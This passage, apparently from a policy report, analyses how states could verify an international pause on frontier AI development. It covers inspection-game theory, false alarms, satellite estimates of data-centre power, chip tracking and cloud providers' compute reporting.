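- If they choose the large site 71 percent of the time, the rival expects about 2.9 at either site.

The third plan is the best available because it leaves no weak point, but it requires inspectors to spend 29 percent of their visits on a site that matters much less. Limited inspection resources are a main theme of *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

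The right value of c for a violation is therefore the coverage where the rival would choose to cheat, and an average can be badly wrong. Suppose monitors would catch 95 percent of violations at the sites that hold nine-tenths of the rival's chips, and 10 percent of violations elsewhere. The chip-weighted average is about 87 percent, well above the 23 percent needed at a hazard of 0.9. But if the remaining tenth of the chips is enough for the rival's purposes, it can cheat with those, facing coverage of only 10 percent, and the pause fails.

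Violators can also choose when to cheat. If inspectors come every six months on a known date, a one-month training run that starts the day after a visit is safe from inspection. If they make the same number of visits on average but at random times, they have about a 15 percent chance of arriving during that month.

Inspectors may also gain by announcing how often they will visit each kind of site, without saying when. Avenhaus and his co-authors call this leadership. Suppose a rival gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 if caught. It won't cheat if the chance of inspection is above 25 percent. Inspectors who don't announce a rate are tempted to save money by skipping inspections once they expect the rival to comply, and the rival can work that out. An announced and binding rate of, say, 30 percent prevents this. But someone has to hold the inspectors to it, which might be difficult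 if each government monitors the other and cuts its inspection budget in a year with no sign of cheating.

### Methods that miss the same things

Verification plans usually combine several methods so that one might catch what another misses. Suppose three methods each find 60 percent of secret sites. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given site 0.4³, or about 6 percent, of the time, so together they find about 94 percent. If they all miss the same sites, together they still find only 60 percent.

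The methods' misses probably overlap in part. Suppose none of the methods can detect 30 percent of secret sites, and each finds 86 percent of the others. Each method alone still finds 60 percent of all secret sites, just as it would if the misses were independent, but together the three find only 70 percent. Suppose a monitor starts at even odds that the rival has stopped, then finds nothing with any of the three methods. It should raise the probability to about 94 percent if the misses are independent, but only to about 77 percent if they overlap in this way.

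A violator that knows which kinds of site all three methods miss will build one of those, and combined coverage will fall from 70 percent to zero. Such a site can be fairly ordinary, because two methods that seem quite different may share a requirement. Both may depend on the rival using a lot of electricity in one place, or both may start from the same list of registered chips. A violator that gets around the shared requirement evades both methods.

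The most useful addition to a monitoring system might therefore be a weak method with different blind spots. Suppose a fourth method finds only 30 percent of sites, including 30 percent of those the other three can't see. Against a violator that exploits the shared blind spot, adding this method raises coverage from zero to 30 percent, while improving any of the original three leaves it at zero.

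Nobody can measure this overlap from detected violations alone, because those exclude any that every method missed. Governments could test it by asking an independent team to set up concealed practice sites and recording which methods find which sites. If two methods each find six sites out of ten, together they find only six if those are the same sites, and up to ten if they are not. Even so, a state with years to prepare may think of hiding places that the team did not.

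### When a report of a stop is false

In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped is conclusive. Suppose instead that a report can be wrong, and let b be the probability, after the report, that the rival really has stopped. A side that stops on the strength of the report gets 1/r if it is true and V₀ if it is false. If the side decides never to stop, it gets 1/(r + λ − α) beside a stopped rival and V_R beside a racing one. Stopping is better if

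b × [1/r − 1/(r + λ − α)] ≥ (1 − b) × (V_R − V₀).

b has to be only about 5 percent with the paper's values, but about 45 percent with the second set. The gap is large because continuing beside a stopped rival wastes 8.3 out of a possible 10 in the paper's case, and only 0.8 out of 3.3 in the other.

A side could also race on briefly and then stop, which is less extreme than never stopping. For the report to beat that option too, b must be about 7 percent in the paper's case and 57 percent in the other, and higher still if waiting would bring better evidence.

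Suppose a side initially gives a 20 percent chance that its rival has stopped. Monitors report a stop in 80 percent of cases where the rival has stopped and in 20 percent of cases where it hasn't. Such a report raises the side's estimate, b, to 50 percent. Under the paper's values, that is more than enough for the side to stop. Under the second set, it is enough for the side to prefer stopping now to racing forever, but not to a short delay.

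A rival that wants to be believed can make false reports more common. If it shuts down its best-known data centre for show and so doubles the rate of false reports to 40 percent, b falls to 33 percent. If it can imitate a stop perfectly, the other side learns nothing from the report and b stays at 20 percent.

A side that stops because of a false report loses 37 percent of its race value under the paper's values and 43 percent under the second set, because its rival never stops. A rational rival past the ceiling would have only a limited reason to deceive it this way, since that rival would want to stop soon afterwards anyway. The deception is more attractive to a side that intends to keep racing whatever happens, and to one that has not yet reached the ceiling and so still gains by racing alone.

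### When an alarm is false

The threat in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to race forever after any departure does no harm in the model, because the model has no false alarms. Real monitors can report a departure that didn't happen, and under this threat one such report ends the pause. If the chance of a false alarm is 2 percent a month, a pause that both sides are keeping has about a 48 percent chance of lasting three years.

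Monitors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then catch violations more slowly. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, include both false alarms and missed violations in a game where the inspector's loss grows the longer a violation goes undetected. Suppose inspectors take a monthly reading of unexplained power use. The reading averages 0 when a rival complies and 2 when the rival cheats, with a month-to-month standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

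| Reading that raises the alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to catch a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 44 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 62 years | 6.3 months |

According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), when inspections continue indefinitely and both players discount the future, a test can be judged solely by its average time to an alarm under legal behaviour and under illegal behaviour. The sides may therefore need to agree only on these two averages.

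Inspectors could do better by waiting four months and testing only the average of the four monthly readings, which varies half as much as a single reading. If they raise the alarm when this average exceeds 1.5, the average time to a false alarm rises to nearly 250 years. A violation takes between 4.8 and 6 months to catch, depending on when in the four months it begins. This test therefore catches violations sooner than the strictest monthly test and raises fewer false alarms.

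*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) finds a similar effect in long-running partnerships. It compares three changes that have the same effect when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before partners receive the accumulated information. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already small. Roughly, this is because partners who receive each piece of evidence as it arrives must act on little evidence at a time, and they end up punishing each other for bad luck.

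This reason for being wary of fast reports differs from the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where every report was true and fast news tempted a side to wait for proof. Patient partners might want slower reports here even if they trusted each other's motives completely. Inspectors still can't take as long as they like, because a pause fails if a violator has time to build a decisive lead. They could easily pool four months of readings if L* is 0.61 and the time unit is ten years, but not if a rival needs only six months to win.

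### What to do after an alarm

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member cheats or if demand is weak. The members keep output low as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it drops below, they all produce freely for a while and then cooperate again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war is a false alarm caused by weak demand. The members still go through with it, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

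A pause could copy this arrangement by limiting how long the sides race after an alarm. But a price war costs a cartel only money, whereas a race raises the chance of disaster. In the pacing example, the hazard is 9 percent a year for as long as the best system is ahead of safety research. If both sides race for one year after a false alarm and then halt, safety research needs another year to catch up, so they are in danger for two years and the chance of disaster is about 16 percent.

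Shorter or gentler punishments would be safer, but they deter less, so monitors would have to trigger them more readily. Pearce, in a 1992 survey quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that this is generally inefficient for a cartel because a wider range of triggers makes it harder to distinguish good behaviour from bad. The best scheme for a cartel reserves the harshest available punishment for the most suspicious evidence. In an AI race the harshest punishment is an endless race, which in the model ends in disaster for both sides. Governments would probably want another severe penalty, such as cutting off chip supplies, that hurts the accused side without making anyone's AI more dangerous.

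They could also require a site inspection after an unexplained reading, before imposing any penalty. Suppose inspectors accuse 5 percent of the innocent operators they inspect. A monthly false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent then becomes a false-accusation rate of about 0.1 percent. But the inspection takes time and may itself miss a violation. The reduction also depends on the meter and the inspection failing for different reasons. If a new customer's legitimate workload looks suspicious both on the meter and inside the building, the inspectors will repeat the mistake.

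Noise alone does not rule out cooperation. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, even if they see only imperfect public signals of each other's actions. The main requirement is that one player's cheating affects the signals differently from another's. The players can then penalise the likely offender and compensate the other, instead of punishing everyone at once.

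For a pause between the United States and China, this favours evidence tied to particular sites, owners and chips. A sudden jump in the quality of the world's AI models might show that someone had cheated, but if it was as consistent with an American violation as with a Chinese one, the only available response would be for both countries to resume. The theorem also assumes that the game lasts long enough to reward patience, which would not be true if a country could win outright with one successful violation.

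## What satellite imagery and chip tracking can show

A monitor has to locate sites and chips before it can gather evidence about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks. The first is to check that a state's declared computing did what the state says it did, and the second is to establish that the state has no undeclared computing, whether at known data centres or unreported sites. Satellite imagery and chip tracking help mostly with the second task, because they can reveal a large site or a missing batch of chips but not what a chip is computing. They are therefore better at catching a state that secretly continues than at confirming that a state has stopped.

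### Estimating a site's computing from above

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses that equipment to estimate how much computing a site holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. In China a plain building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible. Coarse images show cleared land and new roofs, but analysts need images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres or less to count the fans.

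A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products then converts the type, size and number of units into the heat they can remove. From this, analysts estimate the power available to the computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Finally they infer which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server needs. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

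Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the whole site at 237 MW, so the true figure is probably between 170 and 330 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, with a probable range of roughly 120 to 240 MW. These ranges overlap, so the Google site may not have more power than the Huawei site.

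Not knowing which chips a site uses adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. It puts Omaha at 199,000, or about 840 per megawatt, and Horinger at 81,000, or about 480 per megawatt. A monitor who knew a site's power exactly but guessed the wrong chips could misjudge its computing by a factor of nearly two.

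Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment doesn't work for some designs. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. The method also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook one type of cooling for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, their model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

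Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. This coverage is weak evidence of its ability to find a secret site. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases before examining it in overhead imagery, and a government hiding a data centre would not announce it. The database also consists mostly of American sites, so at present it would help China monitor the United States more than the reverse.

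### Why a halted site may look the same

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking a data center's construction than for tracking activity after it is built. Sites change from month to month during construction but hardly at all once finished, and cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there.

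The report's main example is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Comparing images with a company's claims in the same way could reveal that it was still building after it said it had stopped.

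Satellite imagery can support a truthful claim that construction has stopped. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase at Fairwater in January 2025, and satellite images show the unfinished site. If a pause included a halt to new data centres, each side could use such images to confirm that the other had stopped building, without needing its permission. The images would not show why the work had stopped.

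If a company stopped training at a finished site, the building, chillers and substation would still be there, so heat is a better indicator. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to judge whether a new data centre has started up, and a building that had gone cold would be fairly good evidence that its chips were off. But if the company stopped training and kept using the chips to serve customers, they would stay hot. Imagery alone could verify almost no stops of this kind, even if images were taken more often.

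Infrequent imagery can still make construction hard to track. The gaps between the eight images in the Ajman study range from 13 days to more than five months. Those images come from free archives, and a monitor with money can order new ones. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images more often, but each pixel is ten metres across.

Finding an unknown data centre is harder than checking a known one. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but an aircraft sent to check photographed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. In that case, people already knew about the site and had reason to suspect it. Searching a whole country requires far more images. Commercial ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single set covering China would cost roughly $144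 million at the lowest price. Governments have their own satellites and can skip empty land, but someone still has to examine the buildings. Nobody appears to have published a measured average time from taking an image to identifying a data centre in it.

Slow detection may not matter much for a very large new site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A monitor who reviewed each region every six months would probably have two or three chances to notice such a site before it trained anything. A developer that moved chips into an existing building would give much less warning.

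### Small and dispersed sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before the available methods fail. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, it fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

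An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 showed the same pattern, recognising every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missing all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000 figure rests on this single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. The success rate also doesn't count the false leads a search turns up. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 of them.

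Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw the high, steady load of an AI data centre. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, most of them probably for ordinary computing. Millions of electricity customers draw 100 kW. A monitor would also need accurate records from the local electricity company, which a cheating state could prevent it from getting.

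Whether small sites matter depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a site would need to reach each limit if its H100s ran at half their peak speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. The times are this report's own calculations.

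| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Undisguised site visible from space? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 4 months | 320 years |

The sites that imagery misses are too small to do much harm on their own under the looser limit, but a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the stricter one in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The smallest sites that satellites reliably find are more than 600 times larger, so enforcement would have to rely on other methods.

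Whether satellites can find a site depends on its power and cooling, and newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI projects that Omaha will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000, more than twice the number in the table.

A developer might also link several small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart expect training across distant sites to become practical, and suggest that a state willing to cheat could easily afford a cost increase of, say, 30 percent.

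But even a project with 100,000 hidden chips may advance slowly. If an open program had a million H100-equivalents, the twenty sites would have a tenth of its compute. By Gan's equations, a project of that size needs roughly two to four and a half years to build a 12-month lead. Dispersed sites therefore threaten a long pause more than a short one.

### Why the MIRI report prefers tracking chips

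In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should concentrate on chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Their main reason is that a state that already has the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 of them. They add that most data centres do work unrelated to AI. In 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use, so a rule covering every medium-sized site would send inspectors into many irrelevant buildings, including sensitive government ones.

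They also argue that because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced chips that AI needs, monitors could count the chips as they leave the factory and follow them from there. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the necessary high-bandwidth memory and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

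If chip tracking accounts for every new chip, monitors need to find secret stocks only once, when the agreement begins, instead of searching for as long as the pause lasts. Scher and Thiergart also favour watching data centres, which seems right because monitors cannot use a chip register to find stocks that were never on it.

### What each tracking method establishes

Most experience with chip tracking comes from American export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips out of China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that governments and companies could put in place within about a year. The table covers those most relevant to a pause, along with factory monitoring.

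| Method | What it can show | How late | Which chips it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Who bought a chip and where it was sent | Up to months, where reports are periodic | Mostly direct sales; resales are harder to follow |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Depends on the interval between visits | Chips at sites that inspectors can enter |
| Random return requests | That a particular chip is still nearby | One to two days after the request | Registered chips |
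| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is near a known server | Almost at once, when the chip is online | Chips with the feature switched on |
| Factory monitoring | How many new chips exist | No published figure found | New chips only |

Sales records are the least intrusive way to track chips, but Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as low. A chip may pass through several distributors and resellers before it reaches a user, and anyone along the way can forge documents. Some overseas data centres with special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report to the US government twice a year. If a chip leaves on a random day, the next report is due about three months later on average, and it will reveal the loss only if the data centre reports honestly.

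On-site inspectors need to check both the serial numbers and whether the machines work. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled equipment to China and replaced it with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Random return requests can reveal missing chips without a visit. The authority picks serial numbers from a register, and the owner has one or two days to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. If 10 percent of the registered chips are missing, 22 requests have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, however large the stock. If only 1 percent are missing, the same chance takes about 230 requests. At that level, a monitor who requested ten chips a month would need about ten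 months on average to discover the loss, which in Gan's example is quick enough only early in the pause.

### Location checks and the rules in late 2026

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key to prove its identity.

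A fast reply is nearly conclusive evidence that a chip is close to the server, provided that the chip's key and the server are secure and the connection is no faster than the monitor assumes. A slow reply proves little, because a roundabout route delays a reply just as distance does. A disconnected chip can't reply, so the method can't follow a shipment in transit. But if a registered chip stops replying, inspectors have a reason to look for it.

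Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, so cost is not the obstacle. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location check of this kind, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes its software for managing fleets of chips as opt-in.

US law did not yet require such checks as of September 2026. The Chip Security Act would compel the Commerce Department to require them for exported AI chips, but leaves the choice of technique open. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is short of money and modern technology. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027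 would not close the gap.

Washington uses export controls to track American chips abroad, but under a pause Beijing would also want to know about the chips inside the United States. It would have little reason to trust an American register or replies collected by Nvidia's servers. Scher and Thiergart note that each side would also have to worry about hidden weaknesses that a supplier could have built into the chips. Both governments would probably have to run servers and inspect chips in each other's territory, which is a much larger political step than passing the Chip Security Act.

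### Chips sold before tracking began

Most of the chips a cheating state might use in the next few years already exist, and nobody has a complete list of them. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom the figures do not identify individually, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

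Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They describe the number without a known owner only as hundreds of thousands to millions. Smuggled chips would be only part of that total, since some of the chips probably belong to universities and small firms that have never had to report them.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. For a pause between states, the bound may be too low, because chips count as traced when their owner is known, even if their location is not. When they wrote, 78 percent of chips had a known owner, but the sites that Epoch AI had mapped held only 15 percent. A government could secretly take over chips that belong to a known company, and they would still count as traced.

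Existing chips will keep working for years. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because they failed. A hidden stock that failed at that rate would lose less than 5 percent of its chips in ten years, though older chips might fail more often. Manufacturers could add location checks to some existing chips with a software update, but an owner hiding chips would not install it.

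In a normal market, new production would make the hidden stock less important. A million untracked chips are about 5 percent of a stock of 20 million, but they would be about 0.3 percent of the total after two years if the tracked stock doubled every six months. A pause that froze chip purchases would keep the share at about 5 percent. The freeze is still worth having if it also stops the hidden stock from growing, but it makes the initial count more important.

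American sales records also omit the chips that China makes itself. For now these are relatively few. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But Nvidia's output is so large that 11 percent of it could supply many sites of 10,000 chips. Foreign monitors would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there.

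### How long a covert project could stay hidden

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months a covert data centre would stay hidden. Gan's detection times are assumptions, and the AI Futures Project estimates a covert project's chance of success, not how long it would go undetected.

Estimates of how large a hidden cluster could be are only slightly more certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state that actively disguised its sites might hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. The figure of 1.5 million cited in the discussion of Plan A is much higher, but it is for a later date, when the world will probably have many more chips.

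Smaller sites have weaker physical signs, so how long one stays hidden may depend mostly on people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a less robust supplement to these six layers.

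Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. This is more plausible for known data centres than for hidden ones, because someone has to find a chip before attaching a sensor to it. The technical layers also need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. The layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

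Whether someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how loyal its staff are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 people work on one. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 87 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it is only 18 percent, and the project would probably last for years. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a government that frightened one employee into silence would probably frighten the others too.

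In the nearest historical case that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because its inspectors concentrated on individual facilities. The agency later began to use all available information about a state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they judge that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Any figure for such a system's average detection time will be a guess until states have built it and tested it against concealed practice sites.

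## What cloud providers' reports can show

Satellite images and chip registers cannot show whether a busy data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions, but the company that runs the data centre knows more. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which have to record who used which machines, and for how long, to bill their customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use these records to oversee AI developers, much as they use banks' records to look for money laundering.

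Providers keep billing records and usually measure power use and the traffic between machines. Some also measure how heavily each chip is used. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data. A customer can give a false name or rent through a shell company, but would find it very hard to alter the provider's record of the machines and hours it paid for. The records are therefore better evidence of how much computing someone used than of who used it. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so Heim and colleagues suggest closely investigating each one that does, including who ultimately owns the company.

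### Counting the operations

Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit built on these records. For each job, the provider calculates

operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips,

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. The time and the number of chips come from allocation logs, which record the machines assigned to each customer. The provider adds up all of a customer's jobs, checks the total hours against the hours it billed, and reports the result twice a year to the government or an auditor.

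Suppose a customer uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at an average utilisation of 40 percent. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The total is 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run, but 69 times the 10²⁴ limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

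The logs in this example should match a bill for 48 million chip-hours. If the provider billed for 60 million, the other 12 million would need an explanation. At the same utilisation, they would be enough for another 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Whether a customer has crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations depends on details that the provider may not know. The customer's code determines whether the chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same chips, hours and utilisation could produce 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and put the customer over the threshold. The provider may also be unable to measure utilisation. It may then assume a typical figure or estimate utilisation from power use, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

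These estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues say reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations for that many chips, so about 38,000 would be enough.

A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout. This gives the most computation the customer could have done. If that maximum is below the threshold, the customer can't have crossed it with those chips. In the example, the maximum with 8-bit numbers is 3.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, so the provider would have to look more closely.

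### Several providers and late reports

A customer can stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among providers. Suppose it trains for a month with each of three providers in turn, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations each time. The total passes a threshold of 10²⁶, but no provider has seen even half that amount. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has used. At this customer's speed, a run would reach 10²⁶ operations in 75 days, so a rule covering anyone able to reach that total within 90 days would apply to it at all three providers.

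They also argue that splitting a run becomes impractical if the threshold is slightly above the size of current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers. This argument is weaker for a pause with a strict limit. A share of just under 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days, which many more companies could supply. A violator exceeding the limit slightly would need only two or three of these companies.

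Providers could catch more of this by comparing records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one American banks use to share signs of fraud. But the providers are competitors, and Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of customers' training could raise antitrust problems.

Reports twice a year would also be slow. A 100-day run that began just after one report would finish nearly three months before the next. News of a stop would take about three months on average to arrive, plus the time the provider needed to compile the figures. Providers already record some use by the second or the hour, so they could report much more often. A developer that wanted its rival to know it had stopped could ask its provider to publish the developer's total use every day.

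### Whom the provider works for

An outside provider's report is useful because it doesn't come from the developer. But Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They propose counting a company's use of its own chips as if it were a customer's, and they recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. The formula works equally well for a company's own chips, but the company is then reporting on itself.

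Even a provider with no stake in the developer may not want to lose a large customer by reporting it. In a pause between the United States and China, the provider would also be subject to one of the two governments. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to help with intelligence work when told to. In 2022, the US government used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft hand over data from at least 42,000 accounts. Microsoft had proposed in 2017 that technology companies act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" in cyber conflicts, but in 2022 it helped defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia.

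Cloud providers' logs raise the same problem of trust as a chip register, and each government would probably want its own people to check the logs of the other side's providers. Those providers would resist, since the logs could reveal commercial secrets and even military work.

### Telling training from other uses

According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run in 2024 would probably have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Serving customers, by contrast, involves constant internet traffic, and demand usually rises and falls during the day.

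Software can learn these differences. One program, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing system at MIT, could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But identifying the type of model is a different task from determining whether a job is training a model or serving it to users. Researchers in this field have also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, with nobody trying to fool them.

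Even 95 percent accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose 5 of 1,000 large jobs are forbidden training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It will flag about 55 jobs, about 50 of them permitted. Inspectors could still find the list useful, but a single flag should not be grounds for ending a pause.

A violator can also disguise a run by adding fake internet traffic or using the chips less efficiently. This makes the run more expensive, which may deter a company more than a state. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a government's work from outside measurements, such as power use, if the government were trying to hide it.

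Some AI development resembles serving customers even when the developer isn't trying to hide it. In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of the computing goes into running the model to produce those attempts, as it would to answer customers. A developer could also run a finished model as an automated researcher that designs its successor. A log might correctly record this as running a finished model, even though many supporters of a pause want to stop such work. The agreement would have to limit what the model was working on, which allocation logs can't show.

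### Reporting duties in late 2026

The newest American duties took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

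This unit combines a chip's peak speed with the size of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use, not to the number of operations the customer runs. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about 39 days to reach 10²⁴.

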